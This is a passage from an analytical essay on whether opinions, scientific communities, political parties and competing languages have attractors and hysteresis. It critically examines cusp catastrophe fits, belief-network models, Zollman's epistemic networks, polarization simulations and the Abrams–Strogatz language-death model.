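exp(αy + βy²/2 − y⁴/4).

When α = 0, the two most common answers are 1.3 times as likely as the midpoint if β = 1, and 9.5 times as likely if β = 3. A researcher models α and β as weighted sums of measured quantities, such as political leaning and interest in politics, and uses a computer to find the weights that make the observed answers most probable.

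Raoul Grasman, Han van der Maas and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published free software for fitting the cusp model to data in *Fitting the Cusp Catastrophe in R* (2009). They advise researchers to check that the cusp fits much better than a linear regression, and that at least a tenth of the respondents fall in the region with two modes. They also compare the cusp with a smooth S-shaped curve, which can rise very steeply without a second attractor. This comparison is needed because almost any curved relation will fit better than a straight line.

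Van der Maas, Rogier Kolstein and Joop van der Pligt applied the method to attitudes in *Sudden Transitions in Attitudes* (2003). They used 1,387 Dutch people's responses to the statement that the government must force companies to let workers benefit from profits as much as shareholders do. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from total agreement to total disagreement. Political orientation, on a ten-point scale from left to right, served as α, and the total score on twelve questions about political involvement as β. The cusp model fit the answers better than either the linear model or the S-shaped curve.

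The study supports the idea that people more involved in politics hold more divided opinions. Despite its title, it contains no transitions, because each person answered only once. Political orientation is also an odd substitute for information, because it is a lasting trait made up of opinions, while the model is about what happens to one person when the evidence changes.

Even a perfect fit of the cusp to a single survey can't show that people switch suddenly between attitudes. The involved respondents on either side of the threshold could be two permanent kinds of people, whose answers vary a little around their own typical view but never cross the middle. This mixture can give exactly the same distribution of answers as the cusp, so no statistic computed from the survey can favour either explanation. Measuring involvement doesn't help, because strong opinions may lead people to become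 involved.

Stewart was reluctant to add variables to separate the groups because he thought physicists would have missed most of their discoveries that way. But sociologists, unlike physicists, cannot prepare identical samples. Heckman's work on employment showed how easily unmeasured differences between people can be mistaken for an effect of their history, so researchers who leave such differences out of a survey analysis need to justify doing so.

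Repeated interviews can distinguish the two accounts, because Cobb's model has a seldom-discussed implication about how often people change sides. At α = 0 and β = 3, the random disturbances that produce the fitted distribution also carry a person from one attractor to the other. By Kramers's formula, the average wait is about 80 times as long as a small fluctuation in opinion takes to fade. If such a fluctuation fades in a week, an involved person should change sides about every year and a half with no new information, whereas hardly anyone should if the two camps are permanent. Interviewing the same people every month for three years would therefore be far more informative than a larger survey.

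Some statisticians fit the cusp to repeated measurements. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) notes that difficulties in fitting and comparing models have limited the cusp's practical use. It points to a framework that Sy-Miin Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, which treats respondents to a single survey as a mixture of groups and lets people followed over time switch between regimes. But a switch is evidence of a cusp only if its timing depends on the information and the person's involvement in the way the cubic requires.

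Zahler and Sussmann's point about coordinates also applies to Cobb's distribution. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed in 2005 that the number of peaks in this distribution can change if a researcher expresses the same answers on a different scale, for example by taking logarithms. A five-point scale of agreement has no natural unit, so the distribution of an opinion can have two peaks on one reasonable scale and one on another. A sudden change in a person's attitude, if one occurs, does not depend on the scale in this way.

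### Beliefs that pull one another into line

Fitting a cusp to people's answers doesn't explain why an opinion would have attractors. Jonas Dalege, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2016 with their *Causal Attitude Network* model, which describes an attitude as a network of beliefs, feelings and actions that influence one another. Someone who thinks a politician is honest also tends to like her and vote for her, and each of these makes the others more likely.

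The mathematics comes from the Ising model, which physicists devised to explain magnets. Each element of the attitude is +1 if favourable and −1 if unfavourable, and is more likely to agree with its neighbours than to disagree. In the simplest version, every element influences every other equally. The average m, which is the overall opinion, then satisfies

m = tanh[A(m + I)],

where I is the information for or against and A is the person's attention to the issue, which makes each element more responsive to the rest. If A is below 1, there is one solution for every I, and the opinion follows the information smoothly. If A is above 1, there are two stable solutions over a range of I. At A = 1.2 a favourable opinion survives until I falls to −0.05, and at A = 2 until it falls to −0.27.

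For small m, expanding the equation gives the cubic 3AI + 3(A − 1)m − m³ = 0, with α = 3AI and β = 3(A − 1). The derivation gives a reason why the state should return after a push, which Zeeman's models lacked. If someone loses one favourable belief, the other beliefs restore it. The approximation is only local. With I = 0 and A = 1.2, the network settles at 0.66 and the cubic at 0.77. At A = 2, the network settles at 0.96 while the cubic gives 1.73, which is impossible for an average of ones and minus ones. The network still has folds, but at different positions from those the cusp predicts.

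The simplest network has a landscape only if every two elements influence each other equally strongly. People's beliefs may not meet this condition. For example, fear of an illness may well affect someone's opinion of a vaccine more than that opinion affects the fear.

Van der Maas, Dalege and Lourens Waldorp connected such networks to one another in their Hierarchical Ising Opinion Model (2020). *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies* (2025) explains that in this model, people with low involvement have weak, inconsistent attitudes and highly involved people have extreme ones. Highly involved people also start more conversations and are more persuasive. Involvement rises with each conversation and otherwise decays, so more contact makes attitudes more extreme. *Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) uses the same cusp for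 people who move between meeting places, and attention determines whether a person's opinion shows hysteresis. Both models build the cusp into each person, so simulating them doesn't test whether real opinions have one. *Major depression as a complex dynamic system* (2016) builds a similar cusp from symptoms that aggravate one another, with stress in place of information.

Dalege and colleagues tested one consequence of the network account in 2017, using surveys from the American presidential elections of 1980 to 2012. The more strongly connected the attitudes towards a candidate were, the better they predicted how people voted. But strong connections between survey answers do not establish that the beliefs influence one another. Maarten Marsman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network in which all elements influence one another equally can produce exactly the same answers as a model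 in which one hidden trait, such as party loyalty, determines them all. A network fitted to survey answers therefore still leaves open whether stable attitudes are attractors or reflect lasting differences between people.

Dalege and Tamara van der Does came closer to the dynamics in 2022 by interviewing a nationally representative American sample more than once about genetically modified food and childhood vaccines. They used each person's answers to calculate how strongly that person's moral and social beliefs conflicted. People whose beliefs initially conflicted more were more likely to change them later, and the changes tended to reduce the conflict. This is how a ball rolling downhill would behave, but it would behave this way in a landscape with one valley as well as in one with two.

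In *Networks of Beliefs*, Dalege, Mirta Galesic and Henrik Olsson extended the theory to what people think others believe, and reported support for several of its assumptions in two surveys of 973 and 669 people. Surveys like these can show that inconsistent beliefs are uncomfortable, or that attention makes the discomfort matter more. But to find hysteresis, researchers would have to strengthen and then weaken the evidence on one issue for the same people, at more than one speed, and compare those who care about the issue with those who don't. They would also need a new issue or new people for each direction, because Stewart and Peregoy's students stopped showing hysteresis after seeing the drawings once.

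## Groups that stay wrong or stay divided

Dalege and others' networks connect the beliefs of one person. Philosophers of science use similar networks for groups, in which each point is a researcher and a line connects two researchers who see each other's results. Their models show how honest people who reason correctly can all come to believe something false and never find out. Other models describe groups that split into two lasting camps, in science or in politics.

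### How a group drops the better method

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, with African farmers deciding whether to plant a new seed as one example. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher has a *credence*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly they believe the new treatment is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 use the new treatment and the rest use the old one. All of them then update their credences by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the results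 if it is true, divided by their probability if it is false.

Suppose the old treatment works half the time, and the new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. A researcher whose credence in the higher figure is 0.6 tries the new treatment on ten patients, and four recover. This result is (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. Her odds therefore fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × 4/9 = 2/3, which is a credence of 0.4, so she goes back to the old treatment. Even if the new treatment really works 60 per cent of the time, four or fewer of ten patients recover in one case out of six. A researcher who works alone from this starting point abandons the better treatment about 27 per cent of the time when later rounds are included.

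Sharing results gives everyone more data, but it lets the same bad luck discourage everyone at once. Zollman's example has four researchers with credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. The two above 0.5 test it, and each gets a mildly discouraging result, 1.5 times as probable if the treatment is worse than if it is better. If all four hear both results, their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tests it again. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her credence would have been 0.56 and she would have tested it again. When the new treatment is better, both results are discouraging 16 per cent of the time.

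Zollman simulated small groups of researchers 10,000 times for each of three networks. In a cycle, each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. In a wheel, one researcher is also in touch with everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees all the results. The cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six people and found that networks with more of the possible links were less reliable. With six people, discouraging results changed four times as many minds in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

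### Why the false consensus is not an attractor

Once every credence is below 0.5, nobody tries the new treatment. The old one works half the time whether or not the new one is better, so its results provide no evidence about the new one, and credences stop changing. Zollman writes that a population in this state "will never escape".

But nothing pulls the group back into the false consensus. In the model, if a persuasive lecture raises a researcher's credence from 0.4 to 0.45, it stays at 0.45 because no new evidence arrives to move it, whereas an attractor would return it to 0.4. Every credence below 0.5 is a fixed point, as in the equation dx/dt = 0, and the false consensus is an absorbing state. But the true consensus is an attractor. Researchers who believe in the better treatment keep using it, so if bad luck lowers their credence from 0.99 to 0.9, later results raise it again.

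The difference affects how the error can be corrected. Small pushes against an attractor fade, but in an absorbing state of this kind they add up. If one lecture raises credence to 0.45, it stays there until the next raises it to 0.52. Better communication does not help, because nobody has new results to share. One researcher can supply the missing evidence, without the critical mass that a committed minority needs to overturn a convention.

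Whether a researcher settles on the better treatment also depends on how she tests it. Suppose that treatment works 60 per cent of the time. If she starts with a credence of 0.4 that it is better and commits to treating 100 patients with it whatever the early results, her credence ends above 0.5 about 97 per cent of the time. If a colleague instead persuades her to raise her credence to 0.6, and she decides after every ten patients whether to continue, she sticks with the treatment only about 73 per cent of the time.

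Zollman used the history of ulcer research as an example in a 2010 paper. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. From 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren, later with Barry Marshall, used a stain that Palmer had not and found the bacterium that causes most ulcers. However, many doctors resisted the finding for years, which Zollman's model cannot explain because everyone in it takes colleagues' results at face value.

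### How narrow the effect is

Zollman's simulations gave the two treatments almost equal success rates, 0.5 and 0.501. A researcher needs about a million patients to tell 0.501 from 0.499 with a 2 per cent risk of error. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other values, running each at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers each treating 1,000 patients per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the better treatment's rate was 0.51. The advantage vanished at 0.525, where about 1,600 patients are enough to tell 0.525 from 0.475.

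Larger groups also gain little from isolation. With 100 researchers and the original rate of 0.501, the cycle found the better treatment in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20. Zollman had written that the ranking of the networks stays the same at any setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw it reverse, but over most of the range of settings they could not detect any difference between the networks.

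Limiting communication therefore helps only when researchers are few, their samples are small and the treatments are nearly equal. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that data are already scarce in these cases, so withholding some is an odd solution. They prefer researchers who are stubborn or like to explore, and rules about how much data a field must collect before it drops a theory. Both keep the tests going, which prevents the absorbing state.

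Stubbornness can also do harm. In the 2010 paper, which Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes, Zollman found that limited information and extreme initial beliefs each help a community, but together keep it divided for too long. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* weighs several such remedies against the harm of agreeing on a successful theory too slowly.

Experiments with people give mixed results. Mason, Jones and Goldstone found in 2008 that less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. Mason later ran a similar experiment with Duncan Watts, in which better-connected groups earned more even on hard problems. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), Mason and Watts explained that participants copied one another only partially and inaccurately, which preserved variety. In *Collective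 Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), researchers gave groups of AI agents the same tasks and initial answers and varied only who could communicate with whom. Fully connected and hierarchical groups improved most, while sparse groups and rings improved more gradually. These experiments test whether a network spreads good answers. They don't test Zollman's mechanism, because a person searching for high payoffs can always try another spot, whereas Zollman's researchers lose their only source of information when they stop testing.

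Recent theory does not show that communication is generally good or bad for groups. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) separates two effects of watching what others do. One makes a group worse at pooling its information and favours sparse networks, while the other makes it better and favours dense ones. The best network therefore depends on what kind of information people have. In the model of *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), moderate communication brings large gains even when people mostly talk to others like themselves, but unlimited information can do harm. In a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

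### Researchers who distrust each other

Doctors have disagreed for decades about whether Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Some prescribe long courses for "chronic Lyme", but most think these patients have something else. Both sides want to help the patients and can read the same journals, but each distrusts the other's evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, added this kind of distrust to Zollman's model.

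In their version everyone sees everyone's results, but a researcher gives less weight to a colleague whose credence is far from her own. Let d be the distance between their credences, m a number that sets how quickly trust declines, and P(E) how probable she thought the reported evidence E was before she heard of it. Her confidence that the evidence is genuine is

1 − dm(1 − P(E)).

If she and her colleague agree completely, d is 0 and she is certain of the evidence. If dm reaches 1, her confidence is P(E), so the report doesn't change her beliefs. O'Connor and Weatherall tried two rules for colleagues whose beliefs are even further from hers. Under one she ignores them, and under the other she takes their evidence as a sign that the opposite is true.

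Every run without distrust ended in agreement. Of the runs with distrust, across all settings, half ended in lasting division, 40 per cent in agreement on the better treatment and 10 per cent in agreement on the worse one. These proportions depend on the settings chosen. One example shows how distrust can widen a disagreement. Two researchers with credences of 0.6 and 0.3 see the same favourable result. The first researcher's credence rises to 0.88, while that of the second, who partly discounts the result, rises only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the second researcher will discount the next result more.

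The two rules produce similar-looking camps that respond differently when something shifts their members' credences. Suppose m is 1.5 and the believers are almost certain. The believers' evidence then cannot persuade sceptics with credences below about 0.33. If these sceptics ignore the evidence, their credences stay where they are, and an argument that raises a sceptic's credence from 0.1 to 0.2 has a lasting effect. If they treat the evidence as a sign of the opposite, each success of the better treatment lowers their credences, and the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 disappears. The sceptics are at an attractor only in this second case, with 0.33 as the threshold.

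O'Connor and Weatherall cite a 2016 study by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky, in which some conservatives became more sceptical about climate change when they learned that scientists agree on it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested factual corrections on dozens of political topics and found that they hardly ever strengthened the mistaken belief. If most people ignore sources they distrust, rather than moving towards the opposite view, their camps are not attractors, and evidence from someone they still trust could change their minds.

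A temporary division can also outlast the observer. When m is 1, everyone remains open to some influence from the others and the group always agrees eventually, but it takes two or three times as long as a group without distrust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports a similar delay in variations on the model. A historian who looked at such a group halfway through would see two camps and might think they were permanent.

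### Simulated parties that do not reunite

Political division has no equivalent of the better treatment, because many disagreements are about values. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulated a legislature of 100 members in two equal parties. Each member has a position between −1 and 1 on each of ten issues, and positions start out random and unrelated to party. Members meet in random pairs, and one moves towards the other if they are similar enough and away if they are not.

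The distance between two members is a weighted average of their distance on the issues and their party distance, which is 0 within a party and 1 between parties. The weight on party, β, stands for the strength of party identity. A second parameter, α, measures intolerance. If the distance is D, the probability that a member moves closer is

1/(1 + e^(10(D − 1 + α))).

This formula shows why strong party identity can start a division that weak party identity cannot undo. At the start, with α = 0.3, two typical opponents attract each other in about 94 per cent of meetings if β is 0.3, but in only 37 per cent if β is 0.7. Once the parties disagree completely on every issue, D is 1 whatever the value of β, so opponents attract each other in about 5 per cent of meetings, even if party identity weakens.

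With intolerance set to 0.1, the parties reunited only after party identity fell far below the level at which they had separated. With intolerance set to 0.3, they stayed apart even when party identity fell to zero. Macy and colleagues also simulated a shared threat, such as a pandemic, as an eleventh issue on which everyone initially agreed. The threat reunited the parties if it mattered enough, but if it mattered too little, they divided over it as well. At one intermediate strength and level of extremism, about half the runs ended in recovery and the others in full division, even though the settings were identical.

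These results all come from computer simulations. Macy and colleagues did not estimate intolerance or party identity from any real legislature, and they write that the model "remains to be empirically calibrated and tested". They see signs of support in recent American politics, where mask-wearing became a marker of party identity during the Covid-19 pandemic, but they chose that example after the event. An earlier model by Lu, Gao and Szymanski predicted voting in the last 30 US Congresses well, but it used different equations, so its success does not show that this model is accurate.

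Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, also found two stable regimes and hysteresis in a simulation. In one, identities are weak and people have varied contacts, and in the other, identities are strong and groups are uniform. Together, the two simulations show that more than one plausible set of rules can produce hysteresis, but not that people follow any of them.

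### Is division in the US Congress reversible?

Leonard, Lipsitz and colleagues (2021), in *The nonlinear feedback dynamics of asymmetric political polarization*, compared a model with the voting record of Congress. They wanted to explain why Republicans have moved further from the centre than Democrats. Their state variables are the average positions of the two parties' members, x for Republicans and y for Democrats, with 0 as the centre. The Republican equation, with simpler letters than theirs, is

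τ dx/dt = tanh(sx − gy) − x + b.

The term −x pulls the party back to the centre, and b is a small constant lean to the right. Self-reinforcement, s, covers everything that makes an extreme party more extreme, such as leaders who back challengers against moderates. The parameter g measures how strongly the party reacts against its opponents, and the time scale τ is four years. The Democratic equation has the same form.

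The model's input is "policy mood", an annual index that the political scientist James Stimson calculates from many surveys to show how liberal or conservative the public is. Its output is meant to match DW-NOMINATE scores, which place members of Congress on a left–right scale according to how they vote. Leonard and colleagues assumed that parties ignore small changes of mood. In their model, a large conservative swing increases Republican self-reinforcement and may reduce the Democrats', and a liberal swing does the opposite.

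They emphasise that they did not fit their main simulations to data. But the first simulation moved the Democrats left in the early 1960s, which did not happen, so they let the Democrats' sensitivity to public mood grow over the 1960s and 1970s to get a better match. For a formal comparison, they ran three versions of the model 4,000 times each over 1979 to 2019, varying four parameters, and kept the run closest to the historical record.

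| What public mood changes | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁷) | Simulated gap between the parties' extremism in 2019, as a share of the actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcement within each party | 4.37 | 0.80 |
| Reaction against the other party | 5.27 | 0.57 |
| Each party's position directly, without feedback | 9.91 | 0.45 |

The version without feedback clearly does worse. The choice between the other two is less certain, because Leonard and colleagues used the same 21 points in time to pick the best run and to judge it. They could, for example, have fitted the model up to 2000 and tested it on the later years.

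They also conclude that polarization becomes difficult or impossible to reverse once self-reinforcement passes 1, and that Republicans have passed this point and Democrats are close to it. In the years they fitted, the parties moved apart, and the simulations did not include a reversal, which they left to future research. Nor does the conclusion follow from their equation. With g = 0 and b = 0.1, the values they used, a Republican party to the right of centre has exactly one resting position on that side for each value of s:

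| Self-reinforcement s | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting position x | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The Republican position, x, rises smoothly through s = 1, with no fold, and would go back down the same path if s fell. A second attractor appears only when s is above about 1.37, and it represents a Republican party to the left of centre rather than a moderate one. The division persists in the model because s rises with conservative swings, falls with liberal ones and otherwise stays where it is. A long liberal swing would therefore bring the Republicans back towards the centre, although it would also push the Democrats further left. Leonard and colleagues are right that an extreme party responds less to a given swing, since x levels off as s grows, but its movement can still be reversed.

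The longer voting record is also evidence against irreversibility. The same kind of scores show that the parties were far apart around 1900 and came much closer over the following decades. A model of lasting division has to account for that recovery too, and neither Macy's nor Leonard's group tried to explain it.

### Elections and opinion surveys

House elections offer many more observations than the history of Congress. *Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model* (2025) covers races in 435 districts across 21 elections from 1980 to 2020. It treats voters much like the magnets of the Ising model, with the two campaigns' spending pulling them in opposite directions. When both sides spend little, the model has two possible outcomes at the same levels of spending (hysteresis), and the incumbent wins. When both spend more than about $2 million, polarization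 increases sharply. Hysteresis requires a "temperature", or randomness in how people vote, below 1. The estimates were 0.845 for Republican-leaning races and 0.865 for Democratic-leaning ones.

Incumbents who win despite spending less fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one in which past winners are better candidates or represent friendlier districts. These are the lasting differences that Heckman warned about. The economist David Lee addressed this problem by comparing candidates who barely won House races with those who barely lost. The two groups should be almost identical, yet the narrow winners were about 40 percentage points more likely to win the next election. Holding office therefore helps a candidate keep it, which is true state dependence. But this advantage could come from publicity or discouraged challengers, and it does not require voters to influence one another as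 magnets do.

*An affinity based opinion dynamics model* (2025) predicts that as the parties in Congress move apart, opinions within each party become more alike, and voting records show this pattern. Attractors are not the only possible explanation, since voters replacing moderates in both parties would produce the same pattern.

*Data-Driven Modeling of U.S. Ideological Dynamics* (2025) instead starts with Americans' survey answers. The further a political position seems from their own, the less likely Americans are to accept it, and this holds about equally on the left and the right. If people move towards the content they agree with, these answers imply an unstable point slightly to the right of centre, from which opinions drift towards both ends. The simulated drift does not reproduce the spread of opinion that surveys find. Either the drift is real but much slower than in the simulations,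 or opinions change by more complicated rules.

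## The Abrams–Strogatz model of language death

Opinions have no natural unit, but censuses have counted the speakers of some languages for more than a century. Daniel Abrams and Strogatz, both at Cornell, used such counts in *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), a one-page paper in *Nature*. They proposed an equation in which a language can either survive or die out under the same conditions. Most later mathematical work on competition between languages starts from this paper.

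### Two languages competing for speakers

The model has two languages, X and Y, and x is the share of people who speak X. Abrams and Strogatz assume that everybody speaks only one language, that everybody meets everybody, and that the languages themselves do not change. People switch more readily to a language that has more speakers and a higher *status*. The status of X is s, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the social and economic opportunities open to its speakers, and the status of Y is 1 − s. In each unit of time a speaker of Y changes to X with probability c·x^a·s, where c sets the overall rate of switching and the exponent a determines how strongly that rate depends on the share of speakers. When a = 1.31, the probability of switching to a language spoken by a tenth of the population is only about 5 per cent of what it would be if nearly everyone spoke it.

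Speakers move in both directions, so

dx/dt = c(1 − x)x^a s − cx(1 − x)^a(1 − s).

The first term is the flow from Y to X and the second is the flow back. Taking out the common factors gives

dx/dt = cx(1 − x)[s·x^(a−1) − (1 − s)(1 − x)^(a−1)].

The share x therefore stays constant at 0, at 1, and where the bracket is zero. Suppose a is above 1. When X has hardly any speakers, x^(a−1) is close to zero and (1 − x)^(a−1) is close to one, so the bracket is negative and X loses the speakers it has. The same argument applies to Y when Y is rare. Both 0 and 1 are therefore stable, and the fixed point between them is an unstable threshold at

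x* = 1/(1 + (s/(1 − s))^(1/(a−1))).

Below this share a language dies out, and above it the language takes over. The mean value of a in the data was 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the threshold depends heavily on where in that range a lies:

| Status of the language | Share needed to survive, a = 1.06 | a = 1.31 | a = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | over 99.9% | 94% | 82% |
| 0.40 | 99.9% | 79% | 67% |
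| 0.45 | 97% | 66% | 59% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a = 1.31, a language of status 0.40 declines unless about 79 per cent of people speak it. If its share has fallen to 40 per cent, it recovers only if its status rises above 0.53 and so exceeds its rival's. At a share of 18 per cent the required status is 0.62. The model therefore has hysteresis, since a decline caused by a fall in status continues even after the status is restored, unless it is restored early. The model has no fold, however, because extinction remains an attractor as long as the status s is below 1, although raising s moves the threshold share closer to zero. Extinction is also an absorbing state, because nobody in the model adopts a language that has no speakers.

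Abrams and Strogatz overstated their result when they wrote that extinction follows from mild assumptions, mainly that a language's pull increases smoothly with its status and its number of speakers. If the pull were proportional to s(1 − e^(−3x)), which rises steeply and then levels off, each language would gain speakers when it was rare, and both would survive even with statuses of 0.4 and 0.6. Such a curve is plausible, since a few thousand speakers may be enough to support a school and a newspaper. In *A mathematical model of social group competition* (2010), Abrams, Yaple and Wiener acknowledge that the stability of each point depends on the details of the switching probabilities. The claim that two languages cannot coexist therefore depends on the measured value of the exponent a.

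### The fit to 42 regions

Abrams and Strogatz collected figures on endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. They printed four of the fitted curves, for Scottish Gaelic in Sutherland, Quechua in Huánuco in Peru, and Welsh in both Monmouthshire and Wales as a whole. For these they estimated c, s, a and the starting share from the data. They found that a was roughly the same in these very different cultures, which they had not expected.

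Abrams and Strogatz reconstructed some of the 42 histories from a single recent census that listed speakers by age, because they had no series of censuses for those cases. This method assumes that adults keep the language they grew up with, whereas the model describes people who switch. For Wales they had both kinds of data, so they published both fits and took the difference as an indication of the size of the errors. For Quechua they also used the share of Catholic masses offered in the language as an indicator of its past use.

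The assumption that everyone speaks only one language does not hold for Wales either. In 1901 about 15 per cent of people there spoke only Welsh, 35 per cent spoke Welsh and English, and 50 per cent spoke only English. Isern and Fort (2014) point out in *Language extinction and linguistic fronts* that Abrams and Strogatz counted everyone who could speak Welsh as a Welsh speaker. So x fell mostly because parents who spoke both languages raised children who spoke only English, and hardly anyone switched from one language to the other in the way the model describes.

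Isern and Fort also recovered the best-fitting values behind two of the printed curves. For Huánuco, a is 1.98 and the status of Quechua is 0.26, which puts the threshold for Quechua at about 75 per cent. In any region where a larger share of people spoke Quechua, Spanish speakers would have been learning it, and its decline could not have begun. The same problem arises for other languages. Most dying languages were once spoken by nearly everyone in their area, yet under the model a language of status 0.40 that 90 per cent of people speak should be growing. The equation can account for the decline of such a language only after something outside it, such as conquest, migration or a fall in status, has put the language below its threshold.

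For the whole of Wales, a is 0.92 and the status of Welsh is 0.43. When a is below 1, the stability of all three points reverses, so a rare language gains speakers and the middle point becomes the only attractor. With these values, Welsh would settle at about 3 per cent of the population. The curve for Wales, one of the four printed, therefore contradicts the conclusion that two languages cannot coexist. If the estimates of a follow a bell curve, about one region in nine has a value below 1.

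### Bilingual societies and the case for raising status

Belgium, Canada and many other countries have long had two languages. Abrams and Strogatz replied that such countries generally contained separate populations that spoke different languages and had little contact, and that competition began only when they started to mix. Later models support part of this reply. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) describes simulations by Marco Patriarca and Els Heinsalu in which mountains or islands let two languages survive by limiting movement between regions. In one run, a language of status 0.45 even replaced one of status 0.55 when its speakers lived close together. When the same number of speakers were spread more thinly, the lower-status language died out.

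Other models allow people to keep both languages. In one by Jorge Mira and Ángel Paredes, a fraction k of those who learn a new language keep the old one. Bilingual people make both languages more attractive. If the two have equal status and a is 1.31, the equations give a stable mixture when k exceeds 0.38. At k = 0.5, a third of the population speaks only X, a third only Y and a third both. When k is zero, the model reduces to the original, in which an equal division is unstable. The conclusion that one language must die therefore depends on assuming that nobody is bilingual. Mira and Paredes interpret k as the similarity of the two languages. Spanish and Galician, for example, are easier to maintain together than Spanish and Quechua.

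Speakers' attitudes may matter as well as status. The model in *Modeling language ideologies for the dynamics of languages in contact* (2023) allows people to prefer the less prestigious variety, perhaps out of loyalty, and this preference can preserve a variety that would die out if only prestige mattered. But testing the model's forecasts requires data on people's preferences, which exist only for a few small networks.

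Abrams and Strogatz did not regard extinction as inevitable. They cited French in Quebec, where laws, schooling and advertising had slowed the decline, and described these measures as ways of raising status. They reported that if a government adjusts the status parameter s in response to the number of speakers, the equation gains a stable point at which both languages survive.

Suppose a is 1.31, and a government keeps the minority language's status at 0.60 whenever fewer than 40 per cent of people speak it and lets the status fall to 0.45 whenever more do. With status 0.60 the threshold is 21 per cent, so any share between 21 and 40 per cent rises. With status 0.45 the threshold is 66 per cent, so any share between 40 and 66 per cent falls. The language therefore returns to 40 per cent after any disturbance that leaves its share between 21 and 66 per cent. This attractor exists only as long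 as the policy continues, unlike the effect of a single campaign that pushes a language past its threshold and then stops.

### Other equations for the same decline

All the curves that Abrams and Strogatz printed are smooth declines, and many equations produce smooth declines. Isern and Fort tried one in which people switch in only one direction. If w is the share who can speak the minority language, w falls at the rate

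γ(1 − w)^α w^β,

where γ sets the pace, and α and β describe how hard it is for the dominant language to gain speakers and for the other to lose them. Without help from policy, the minority language always dies out. On the same four data sets, this equation's error was never larger than that of the Abrams–Strogatz model, with the same number of adjustable parameters.

With the values fitted for Wales, both models take Welsh from 50 per cent in 1901 to about 14 per cent in 2021. One then leads to extinction and the other to a permanent minority of 3 per cent. A century of census data cannot distinguish these outcomes, because the curves separate only after the data end.

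In 2010, Anne Kandler, Roman Unger and James Steele fitted two further models to census data on Britain's Celtic languages, according to the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography. In the first, being bilingual is only a stage on the way to speaking English. In the second, the diglossia model, people also want the older language for particular settings, such as chapel or home. Both reproduced a century of decline. *Identity-Based Language Shift Modeling* (2025) notes that the extra demand in the diglossia model can lead to lasting coexistence, so models that fit the same data may again predict different outcomes.

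Geography adds to the uncertainty. Brown and Wrathmall (2023), in *Geographical modelling of language decline*, simulated the retreat of Cornish and Welsh across real maps, assuming that people mostly copy those who live nearby and are biased towards English. The simulation's errors were about as large as those of the Abrams–Strogatz equation. It predicted that Welsh would die out around the year 4000 when fitted to the number of speakers over time, and around 2600 when fitted to a map of the 2011 census. Neither date deserves much trust, and Brown and Wrathmall advise taking the later one "with a pinch of salt".

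A deeper problem, raised by Zhang and Gong (2013) in *Principles of parametric estimation in modeling language competition*, is that nobody can say what social conditions correspond to a particular value of status. Researchers obtain the value by fitting the model to the curve of decline, so saying that Quechua is declining because its status is 0.26 only restates the decline. For status to explain the decline, researchers would have to measure it separately, for example from wages, school places or the language of job advertisements, and then use it to predict the curve.

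Zhang and Gong tried to do something similar with equations from ecology for two competing species. They calculated each language's influence from the number of its speakers and their distance from the place of competition, and its rate of inheritance from the shares of monolingual and bilingual people. For Wales they used mostly 1901 figures, and their results differed from later censuses by no more than about 3 per cent of the population maximum. But they took that maximum from the 2001 census, so this was not a pure forecast.

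Their method also guarantees that one language replaces the other. Their formulas always make the influence of the first language on the second exactly one divided by the influence of the second on the first. When both languages have the same maximum, as Zhang and Gong assume, the equations can only end in replacement. For Singapore, where they fitted data up to 2010, the model predicts that Mandarin would replace English as a household language. In Singapore's 2020 census, 48 per cent of residents named English as the language they spoke most at home, and 30 per cent named Mandarin. The forecast could be shown to be wrong because the parameters were measured, which is an advantage over fitting status.

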